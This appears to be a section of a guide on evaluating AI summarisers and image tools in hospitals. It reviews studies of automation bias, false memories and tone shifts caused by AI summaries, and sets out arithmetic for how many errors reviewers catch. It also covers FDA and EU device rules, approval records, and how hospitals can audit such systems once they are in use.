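The researchers first had ChatGPT and Gemini each summarise two 25-second clips five times. Centrum.cz's *AI vynechala v souhrnu videa polovinu klíčových detailů* describes the clips, which were made in the video game Grand Theft Auto V and show a red car turning right and hitting a pedestrian, who falls and gets up again. One clip has a stop sign at the junction and the other a yield sign. All 20 summaries contained errors, between 7 and 21 each according to TecnoAndroid's *Riassunti IA, ChatGPT e Gemini riscrivono i ricordi di chi legge*,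 and 19 left out the collision. On average, the summaries omitted 51.6% of the 19 details the researchers considered central.

In the second part, 328 people watched the scene and, one to two days later, read a ChatGPT summary. Half read a version with the correct road sign and half read one with the wrong sign. The researchers then asked which sign had been in the video and told participants to answer from their memory of the video. Of those who read the accurate summary, 83.6% answered correctly, compared with 44.8% of those who read the misleading one.

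TecnoAndroid concludes that the researchers implanted a false memory in more than half of the misled readers. That is too strong, since 16.4% of those who read the accurate version also got the sign wrong. The study also had no group without a summary, so it can't show how many people would have remembered the sign unaided. If that figure were 65%, for example, the accurate text raised the share of correct answers by about 19 points and the misleading text lowered it by about 20. Some participants may also have forgotten the sign and relied on the misleading text, which would produce the same wrong answer without altering a memory.

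The researchers told some participants that an AI had written the summary and others that a professional transcriber had. Among the misled readers, 46.3% of the first group and 43.4% of the second were right, which is not a significant difference. If the groups were equal in size, the confidence interval for the benefit of the AI label runs from about −12 to +18 percentage points. The label could therefore help modestly, but even an 18-point gain would leave these readers far below the 83.6%.

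Clubic's *L'IA vous fait croire à des événements qui n'ont jamais existé* presents the experiment as a challenge to the legal role of human review. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that the people who oversee high-risk systems can overrule an output and know about the tendency to trust machines too readily. But knowing that an AI wrote a text is not the same as knowing that the text may be wrong, and these participants could not go back to the video. The experiment is therefore better evidence about witnesses than about supervisors who have the recording in front of them.

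It also tested only one detail of an animated scene, and many viewers probably had no reason to notice that detail. The inserted error was a changed sign, so the experiment can't show whether people would forget the collision after reading a summary that omits it. *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories in Witness Interviews* (Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) tested more details by asking five misleading questions to 200 people who had watched a video of a crime. Clubic reports that a chatbot interviewer produced three times as many false memories as no interview, but suggestive questions may affect memory differently than a summary does.

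The animation may not be the main reason the models missed the collision. *Evaluating Video LLMs' Understanding of Corner Cases in Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives examples of video models that overlooked obvious events on the road or described real collisions as near misses. These are individual examples, so they don't show how often the models make such errors.

Police departments in the United States already use AI to turn body-camera recordings into reports. TecnoAndroid cites one report in which an officer turned into a frog, because the film *The Princess and the Frog* was playing in the background. Any reviewer would catch that error, but a sentence that misreports a road sign looks like any other. According to Techno-Science, the researchers want to study summaries of police video next. Such a study could also randomly assign half of the officers to write down what they remember before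 they see the summary and half to do so after.

### What a more positive summary does to buyers

A summary can influence a decision through its tone as well as its facts. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Somane and colleagues, 2025) measured changes in tone by having GPT-4o-mini label each source text and its summary as positive, neutral or negative. The labels differed in 26.42% of cases, averaged over six models. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* rounds this to 26.5% and describes it as the share for product reviews, but the average also includes news interviews. The average for reviews alone is 22.4%.

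The labelling model's errors may account for part of this. In a check on 500 reviews, its labels matched the customers' star ratings 92% of the time. If it erred independently on a review and its summary, up to 15% of pairs could appear to differ when nothing had changed. The true figure is probably lower, since a model that misreads a review may well misread its summary in the same way.

The researchers then recruited 70 people and asked whether they would buy products such as headsets, headlamps and radios. Participants said yes in 84% of cases after reading the AI summaries, compared with 52% after reading the original reviews. The paper's "32% more likely" is a difference in percentage points, and the relative increase is about 60%. The price people were willing to pay rose by 4.5%.

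The difference is large, but it applies to an unusual kind of summary. Alessa and colleagues say in their reply to reviewers that they used only cases in which a model had turned a neutral or negative review into a positive summary. In an earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, only about 4% of review summaries changed in this way. The most common change was from positive to neutral, which might make people less likely to buy. A 32-point effect in 4% of summaries would raise purchases by about 1.3 points overall, before counting any changes in the other direction.

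The statistical test also overstates the certainty of the result. With these percentages, the reported chi-squared value of 78 requires nearly 700 answers, or about ten per person, and an ordinary chi-squared test treats them all as independent. The effect is still unlikely to be due to chance, because a gap this large would be significant among 70 people who answered once each.

Nobody read a summary that kept the review's tone, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a changed tone from the effect of reading a shorter text. It also included no human-written summaries, and Alessa and colleagues agree that it can't show whether AI changes the tone more than a human summariser would.

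The study is good evidence that people's stated choices follow the text in front of them when they have little reason to check it. It is much weaker evidence about decisions with serious consequences. A doctor has training, other information about the patient and usually access to the record, which could all reduce the effect. In Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something*, Alessa suggested that changes of tone could matter in summaries of healthcare documents or of students' profiles for school admissions, but the experiment didn't test either.

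### Clinicians with wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that gives the clearest estimate of this bias among radiologists. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a finding is. With each mammogram, they saw a suggested rating that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

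| Experience of the readers | Correct ratings, suggestion right | Correct ratings, suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Part of each gap comes from correct suggestions helping the readers, so the table can't show how much worse they did than they would have done alone. The "AI" was also simulated, and it gave wrong advice far more often than a product a hospital would buy.

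Other experiments also indicate that people do worse with wrong advice than with no advice. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports an experiment in which 259 clinicians made treatment decisions with and without AI predictions. When the predictions were wrong, the clinicians were significantly less accurate than on their own, and they both overtreated and undertreated more patients. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation with 223 healthcare professionals in which correct advice helped a great deal and wrong advice made them less accurate than they were with no advice.

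A hospital might respond by withholding doubtful outputs, which the study of 259 clinicians also tested. Accuracy recovered when the software withheld its wrong predictions, but clinicians were still more likely to fail to treat a patient who needed it than when they worked alone. This increase appeared among clinicians who were new to AI but not among those with experience of it. Some people may take a missing output as reassurance, so a trial should include withheld outputs as well as wrong ones.

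Whether people think advice came from a person or an AI seems to matter little. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice, but the researchers presented some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice lowered accuracy whether or not it was presented as AI advice. Together with the crash experiment, this suggests that a hospital shouldn't expect much from an "AI-generated" label alone.

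Training may help more. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* found a strong protective effect of further training (odds ratio 0.09) in a simulation of breast imaging decisions, but only 20 residents took part, and they read descriptions instead of images. Explanations are less promising because, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, they do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in a wrong recommendation. The same review notes that people defer more when an output is hard to verify, which is a reason to make the source quick to check.

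### Evidence that review works

Trials of working systems have more favourable results than experiments with many deliberate errors. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists assessed cases with and without AI, in random order. The AI clearly improved their accuracy. In 32 observations (0.6%), they were less accurate after seeing its answer, but they had adopted a wrong answer from the model in only 12 of these (0.2% of all observations).

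These percentages count all AI-assisted observations, about 5,300, and the model was right in most of them. The risk when the model is wrong depends on how often it is wrong. If it erred in 5% of observations, the pathologists adopted a wrong answer in roughly one in 22 of those cases. If it erred in 1%, they did so in more than one in five. The overall rate is more useful to a hospital with similar cases, while the rate among wrong answers matters more for predicting what would happen with a worse model.

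*A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports on a randomised trial of AMIE, a medical language model. General cardiologists found clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5% of its responses. The paper concludes that cardiologists identify most such errors, and that cardiologists with AMIE made fewer errors overall. However, the 6.5% counts only errors the cardiologists noticed. Inserting known errors in advance would let researchers measure how many the cardiologists miss.

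A third trial, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, looked for signs that doctors were copying an AI. Software could barely distinguish notes written with a chatbot's help from notes written without it, which makes wholesale copying unlikely. The result is weak evidence about errors, because one false statement adopted in 50 notes would hardly change how a doctor's notes look.

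*CARE* (2026) comes closest to measuring a catch rate for summaries. It tested software that flags possible omissions and unsupported sentences. Three clinicians, given both the source and the summary, highlighted important sentences that were missing from the summary. They found 50.4% of the omissions without the software and 60.3% with it, which was not a significant increase. Including omissions that the software flagged but the clinicians did not highlight raises the second figure to 79.0%, but the study did not record whether the clinicians accepted each flag. Even with the software, they removed or rewrote only 56% of the sentences with hallucinations.

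All three clinicians had co-authored the study and knew they were looking for omissions, so a doctor at the end of a shift may well be worse at finding them.

### How many errors reach the decision

A catch rate of 50%, or even 40%, can be good enough if the original error rate is low. Suppose 5% of outputs contain an error that would change the decision, and reviewers catch 40% of these. Then

errors that reach the decision = 5% × (1 − 40%) = 3%.

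Reviewers can also introduce errors by changing outputs that were correct. If 950 of 1,000 outputs are correct and reviewers wrongly change 1% of those, they add about 10 errors.

| Per 1,000 cases | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|
| Output without review | 50 |
| Output with review | 30 |
| Output with review, including false corrections | 40 |

Whether 30 or 40 is acceptable depends on how often people go wrong without the system. If doctors who work from the full record make the wrong decision in 6% of cases, the system helps even when false corrections are counted. If they do so in 2%, it makes things worse, and reviewers would have to catch at least 60% of the errors to match that rate, even if they made no false corrections. The group that sees only the original provides this comparison, but only if its members get as much time as they would have at work. With an hour per record, which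 no clinic can give them, doctors will make better decisions than they would with almost any summary.

The comparison should also include the time saved. If review takes three minutes and reading the record takes ten, a hospital could use some of the seven minutes saved for a second check of the drugs and follow-up tests.

The catch rate can also change when the system does. Suppose a developer halves the error rate from 5% to 2.5%. If reviewers still caught 40% of errors, 1.5% of cases would end in a wrong decision. But if errors become so rare that reviewers stop looking and catch only 10%, 2.25% of cases would end in a wrong decision, and half the expected improvement would be lost. The remaining errors may also be the more plausible ones.

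Automatic checks raise a similar problem. If software catches half of the errors in the original example and reviewers independently catch 40% of the rest, 1.5% remain. If reviewers notice only the errors that the software has flagged, 2.5% remain. The tester should run the trial with the automatic checks on and calculate the reviewers' catch rate from the errors the software misses.

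## Approving the system and monitoring it in use

After testing, the hospital has to decide what people may use the system for. This decision is rarely a simple pass or fail, because a system can meet some requirements in its specification and miss others.

### A conditional approval

Suppose a hospital wants to take liver CT scans at half the standard dose and denoise them. Clinicians agreed on the limits in advance, and radiologists have compared the denoised scans with standard scans of the same patients, each of whom had at most one lesion. The figures in the table are invented, but most of the loss affects small lesions, as it did in the study by Njølstad and colleagues.

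| Requirement | Limit, compared with the standard dose | Result (95% confidence interval) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find lesions over 10 mm | At most 5 points fewer | 1 point fewer (3.4 fewer to 1.4 more), 400 lesions | Met |
| Find lesions of 5 to 10 mm | At most 5 points fewer | 15 points fewer (21 to 9 fewer), 200 lesions | Failed |
| Avoid false lesions in healthy livers | At most 3 points more | 0.3 points more (1.6 fewer to 2.3 more), 300 patients | Met |
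| Find lesions in children | At most 5 points fewer | No cases | Unknown |

Staff can't follow a condition like "large lesions only", because nobody knows the size of a patient's lesions before the scan. The hospital has to turn it into a list of reasons for a scan that make the denoiser acceptable to use. The list can include deciding whether to drain an abscess, because an abscess that needs draining is usually several centimetres wide, but it can't include searching for metastases, where a 6 mm lesion matters.

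The approval record should fit on one page, so that the people running the scanner will read it.

| Entry | Liver denoiser |
|---|---|
| System | Version 2.3, on one named scanner model, at half the standard dose |
| Permitted use | Deciding whether an adult's liver abscess needs draining |
| Evidence | The table above, with the date of the test and the names of those who ran it |
| Known failures | Misses lesions of 10 mm or less more often than the standard scan |
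| Uses ruled out | Searching for metastases; scanning children; any other scanner or dose |
| If in doubt | Open the image without denoising, then consider a standard scan |
| Who may stop it | Any radiologist for one patient; the radiologist in charge that day for everyone |
| Next review | After any software change, and in six months at the latest |

The hospital should also print the limit in every report. A doctor who opens the scan a year later may know nothing about the approval, and could take a clean-looking liver as evidence that the patient had no metastases. The person authorized to stop the system has to be on duty, because a committee that meets once a month could leave a faulty version running for weeks.

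*Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* describes a system in Taiwan whose language model, during testing, sometimes produced an average body temperature that was not in the patient's record. The developers tightened the prompt and required nurses to confirm every note, but judged the remaining risk unacceptable for vital signs. They now show the original vital signs directly and use the model only for text, such as abnormal findings in radiology reports.

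### Which rules are binding

A denoiser for medical scans is a medical device under US law. Section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act exempts some software that supports clinical decisions, but not software that acquires, processes or analyses a medical image. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) lists image enhancement among the functions that remain devices. The guidance does not cover what evidence a device needs.

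Companies often bring scanners and image software to market through a 510(k), a submission to show that a product is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. The FDA suggests its sFRC tool to developers preparing such submissions for CT scanners, MRI scanners and image-processing software, but does not require it.

A company that plans to change its model can submit a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), which describes the changes and how the company will test them. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without a new submission. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's client alert, the first plans appeared as early as 2020, several years before Congress authorised them. A hospital should ask to see the plan, because an update that stays within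 it could still stop the system from working for that hospital's particular use.

Many summarisers may fall outside the device rules. To be exempt, software must meet four criteria:

- It does not process medical images or signals.
- It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
- It supports or makes recommendations to a health professional.
- It lets the professional review the basis for these independently, so that she need not rely primarily on the software.

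Under the FDA guidance, patient summaries such as discharge papers meet the third criterion. Software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails the fourth because the professional is unlikely to have time for a review, so it counts as a device. Software that makes recommendations to patients is also a device. The guidance recommends that the output identify missing or corrupted inputs, such as Mrs K's drug chart, for the professional.

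The FDA doesn't intend to enforce device requirements for software that turns a radiologist's written findings into a proposed summary with a diagnostic recommendation, as long as a professional reviews and finalises the summary. If the software analyses the image, it stays under FDA oversight. An expert quoted in AuntMinnie's *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance* says the previous version of the guidance would have regulated both kinds of software. More summaries can therefore reach doctors without FDA review, and the hospital's own tests may be the only independent check on them.

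Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017, software is a device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosing, monitoring or treating disease. A tool that only stores or retrieves notes normally isn't a device, while one that tells a doctor which drugs to continue probably is. It is less clear whether a summariser that only shortens a record is a device, and much depends on what its manufacturer claims for it. Unlike US law, the regulation has no exemption for software that lets a doctor review the basis for its output, so the same summariser might be a device in the EU but not in the US. As adopted, the regulation puts software that informs diagnosis or treatment in class IIa or higher, which requires an assessment by an outside body.

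In August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that, according to its web page, is neither draft nor final guidance and proposes no change of policy. According to Lenz (2026) in *Regulating a Moving Target*, the paper contains 26 questions, and comments are due by 19 October. As Covington reads the paper, a manufacturer must evaluate the finished device even when another company supplies the underlying model, and the FDA wants suggestions for detecting and handling updates to that model.

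The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper*, by the consultancy Innolitics, argues that this would save companies time and money and give the FDA more evidence. The monitoring options it lists are repeating the original tests, having independent clinicians review samples, and watching for drift in the data. All of these find errors only after the product is in use, and reviewing samples finds rare errors slowly.

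| Rule or document | Status in October 2026 | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| US exemption for decision software | Law | Image software remains a device; some summarisers do not count as devices |
| FDA guidance on the exemption | Nonbinding | Shows how the FDA intends to apply the law |
| FDA discussion paper on generative AI | Request for comments | Creates no duties |
| sFRC | Research tool | Optional |
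| EU Medical Device Regulation | Law | A summariser with a medical purpose is a device |

### A summary tool in seven hospitals

A preprint by Bodanki and colleagues, dated the end of August 2026, evaluates IP Insights, a summary tool built into the Epic record system, in a group of seven hospitals. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) reports the main results. The 12% in its headline is a share of claims. Software split 671 summaries into 40,452 claims and flagged 11.79% of them as hallucinations, or about 7 of the 60 claims in an average summary. The share of summaries with at least one flagged claim must be higher, and would be close to 100% if errors were independent.

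Yesil Science's claim that the tool fabricated nearly one in eight facts is based on an automatic detector's flags, which don't establish it. The detector agreed with doctors on 96.95% of claims, but that check covered only 295 claims from five summaries. If 12% of the claims were wrong, a detector that never flagged anything would have agreed on about 88%. If the 3.05% disagreement rate held everywhere, the true rate of fabrication could be anywhere from 8.7%, if every disagreement was a false alarm, to 14.8%, if every one was a missed error. Five summaries are too few to be confident even of that range, and it doesn't show how many errors could harm a patient.

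The tool used 5.8% of the available notes on average, which Yesil Science calls cherry-picking. Notes in a hospital record repeat each other, however, so a tool that skips 94% of them doesn't necessarily miss 94% of the facts. Some tools also leave out notes by design. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* describes an earlier Epic tool at UC San Diego that read only discharge summaries and doctors' notes from emergency departments and outpatient clinics. It could handle at most 8,192 tokens of input and output together, or roughly 6,000 English words. If a stopped drug is mentioned only in a note that the tool never reads, improving the model won't get it into the summary. Finding out how often this happens requires checking the key facts against the full record.

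When users generated a summary again, the new version had the same meaning as the first in only 37.9% of 385 pairs. Some of the differences may be harmless, but a hospital investigating an error can't count on recreating the text the doctor saw.

In a survey, 45.9% of clinicians felt comfortable relying on the output with little verification. This is worrying because there were about seven flagged claims per summary. Yesil Science instead takes the figure as a sign of scepticism.

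### Keeping records and retesting

For each output, the hospital should keep

- the original data, which for MRI means the raw measurements as well as the finished image,
- the output exactly as the user saw it, and any changes the user made,
- the version of the model, the prompt and the settings, and
- a list of the files the system received and those that failed to load.

Vendors don't always tell hospitals which version of a model they are using. In *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation*, a study at a Japanese hospital, the investigators had no access to the model version, its settings or its limits on text length. A hospital in this position can't tell whether a rise in errors comes from a new model or from changes in its own notes. Its contract should require the vendor to give advance notice of changes. The hospital can also run the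 same 20 records through the system every week and look for sudden differences in the output.

After any change to the model or prompt, the tester runs the same reference cases through the old and new versions. A change to the scanner software or the note layout also calls for a retest. The totals can hide a new fault. If both versions include 285 of 300 key facts, the new one may still have recovered ten facts and lost ten others, all about drugs that patients had stopped taking, so the tester has to read the cases that changed. As in the test for hidden instructions, running the old version twice shows how much its output varies when nothing has changed.

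A retest with 50 cases has a 61% chance of missing a new fault that affects 1% of outputs, compared with 5% for the 299 cases calculated earlier. Some of the cases also need replacing over time so that developers don't end up tuning the system to them.

### Random and targeted audits

An audit checks outputs from ordinary use against their sources. The formula used earlier to size the test set also gives the chance that an audit of randomly chosen outputs will include at least one with an error.

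| Error rate | 100 outputs | 300 outputs | 1,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 26% | 63% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 3% | 10% |

These figures assume that the auditor recognises every error. If she catches half of them, the 63% in the first cell falls to 39%. In the *CARE* experiment, two clinicians working without software found 70% and 63% of the omissions, but the third found only 20%, so leaving an audit to one person is risky.

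Small audits are also slow to detect when a system gets worse. Suppose the hospital investigates whenever a monthly audit of 100 outputs finds three or more errors. At an error rate of 1%, this rule gives a false alarm about once a year. If the rate doubles to 2%, the audit misses the change in about two months out of three. Combining several months' results helps, provided the system's version has not changed in between.

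Finding rare, harmful errors requires targeted checks. Suppose a system writes 10,000 summaries a month and 10 of them contain a dangerous error about a drug. Of the 10,000 summaries, 500 are for cases where doctors stopped a drug, and these 500 contain 8 of the 10 errors. A random audit of 100 summaries has a 10% chance of including at least one error if it draws from all 10,000, and an 83% chance if it draws only from the 500. Software could also compare all 500 summaries with the drug charts and pass only the mismatches to a person.

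The hospital should do both the targeted audit and the random one, and report the results separately. The targeted audit measures the error rate only for patients who had a drug stopped, and it won't find kinds of error that nobody expected.

### What the checking costs

Stanford doctors tried AI drafts of hospital-course summaries in a ten-week pilot. According to epocrates, a medical news service, 11 hospital doctors received the drafts by email overnight and could use, edit or ignore them. Hughes of TechTarget reports that the measured time saving was 2.9 minutes per summary, which was not statistically significant, although the doctors felt they had saved much more. Of 100 reviewed summaries, 25% had omissions, 20% had inaccuracies and 2% had hallucinations. The 2% is a share of summaries and the Epic study's 11.79% is a share of claims, so the two can't be compared directly.

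Checking every claim in a summary would take longer than the 2.9 minutes saved. At ten seconds per claim, 60 claims take ten minutes. If the doctor checks only ten high-risk claims, such as drugs, doses and follow-up dates, she needs less than two minutes and still saves some time, but she may miss an error among the other 50.

Links to the sources can make checking faster. In a pilot described in *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, doctors who relied on linked summaries of heart failure patients' records often reviewed the records faster without losing accuracy.

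Some of the time saved may come from doctors checking less. Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record-Based Large Language Model*, compared AI-written and doctor-written summaries in a pilot of 100 admissions. Junior doctors edited a smaller share of the AI text, but senior doctors found more inaccuracies in it, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*. A hospital that monitors only how much its doctors edit could mistake careless review for a better system.

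Besides time savings, the Stanford researchers link the drafts to lower burnout. According to epocrates, they warned that this gain could disappear if hospitals respond by giving doctors more patients. A heavier workload would also leave doctors less time to review the drafts.

The time an audit takes depends little on the number of summaries. If the hospital checks 100 random and 100 high-risk summaries a month at eight minutes each, it spends about 27 hours. With 1,000 summaries a month, a saving of 2.9 minutes each adds up to 48 hours, which is more than the audit takes. Below about 550 summaries a month, the audit takes more time than the summaries save. A smaller hospital could share the random audit with others that use the same version on similar records, but it would still have to check local risks, such as a drug chart that often fails to load.
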